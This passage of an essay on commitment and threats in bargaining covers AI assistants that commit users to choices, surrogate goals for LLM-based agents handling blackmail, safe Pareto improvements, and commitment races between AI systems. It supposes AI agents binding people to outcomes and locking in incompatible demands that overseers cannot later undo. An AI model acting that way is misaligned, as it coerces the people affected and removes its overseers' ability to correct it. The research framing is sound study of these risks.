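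Even everyday commitments can be coercive. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the example of Rita and Robert, who want to go to different restaurants. If Rita's AI assistant commits her to her choice, Robert has to go along with it or find a way around the assistant. Her commitment may save them an argument, but it settles the matter in her favour.

One proposal would leave threats in place and reduce the harm they do. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes giving an agent an extra goal that it cares about as much as the original one, so that people threaten the extra goal instead. Suppose Patrick has an AI agent that handles blackmail for him, and it treats the deletion of a worthless file as being as bad as his exposure. John can then threaten to delete the file. If the agent pays 60 per cent of the time, Patrick loses

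- 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 5,000 = $2,600 on average when John threatens exposure,
- 0.6 × 1,000 = $600 when he threatens the file.

John collects as much as before, so he has no reason to resist the change, whereas a commitment never to pay would take his income away. But he has to believe that the agent cares about the file, or he will go back to threatening exposure. He also needs a reason to threaten to delete the file instead, and one might be that the police are less likely to take an interest. If he has no such reason, Patrick could give him one by making the agent slightly less willing to pay when John threatens exposure. That could hurt Patrick if John doesn't understand the scheme and threatens exposure anyway.

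Surrogate goals, like the countries' token game, are a kind of safe Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying such schemes, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, because AI systems with strong commitments might lock in incompatible demands. The schemes can make a conflict less harmful without any agreement on what is fair. But the Center warns that, unless the schemes are adopted early enough, AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that rule the schemes out.

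### How far weak commitment disarms threats

If nobody could make a strong commitment, John would have to rely on resolve to expose Patrick when doing so would also hurt John. Patrick would have good reason to doubt him, so many threats of this sort would fail. But Patrick would still be vulnerable to a blackmailer who would enjoy exposing him or lose nothing by it, since such a person needs no commitment.

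A threat of large harm can also work when the commitment behind it is weak, just as it can when the threat has decayed. If exposure would cost Patrick $1,000,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance that John would expose him would be enough to extract $1,000. The prime minister's letters work this way. They are secret, so no enemy can check what they say, but the possibility that they order retaliation deters attack. Weak commitment is therefore most likely to make a threat fail when the harm is moderate and the threatener would lose a lot by inflicting it.

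Limiting the power to commit can also make the victim less able to resist threats. If Patrick's resolve to refuse is weak and John can see that, a strong threat will succeed against Patrick. Patrick is safest when blackmailers can't bind themselves but can see that he won't pay. A rule that limited everyone's power to commit would remove both the blackmailer's commitment and the victim's, along with promises like the hitchhiker's.

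To find out how dangerous commitment races are, researchers could have people or AI agents divide land of which one side can use only half. They could vary how often commitments bind and whether the other side sees them in time. If the parties still settled on compatible demands, that would suggest Yudkowsky's reply applies beyond even splits of 12 euros. If conflicts became more common as commitments became stronger, Kokotajlo's worry would have experimental as well as theoretical support. Answering Dai's doubt instead requires a rule that tells an agent how often to refuse without first defining what is fair.
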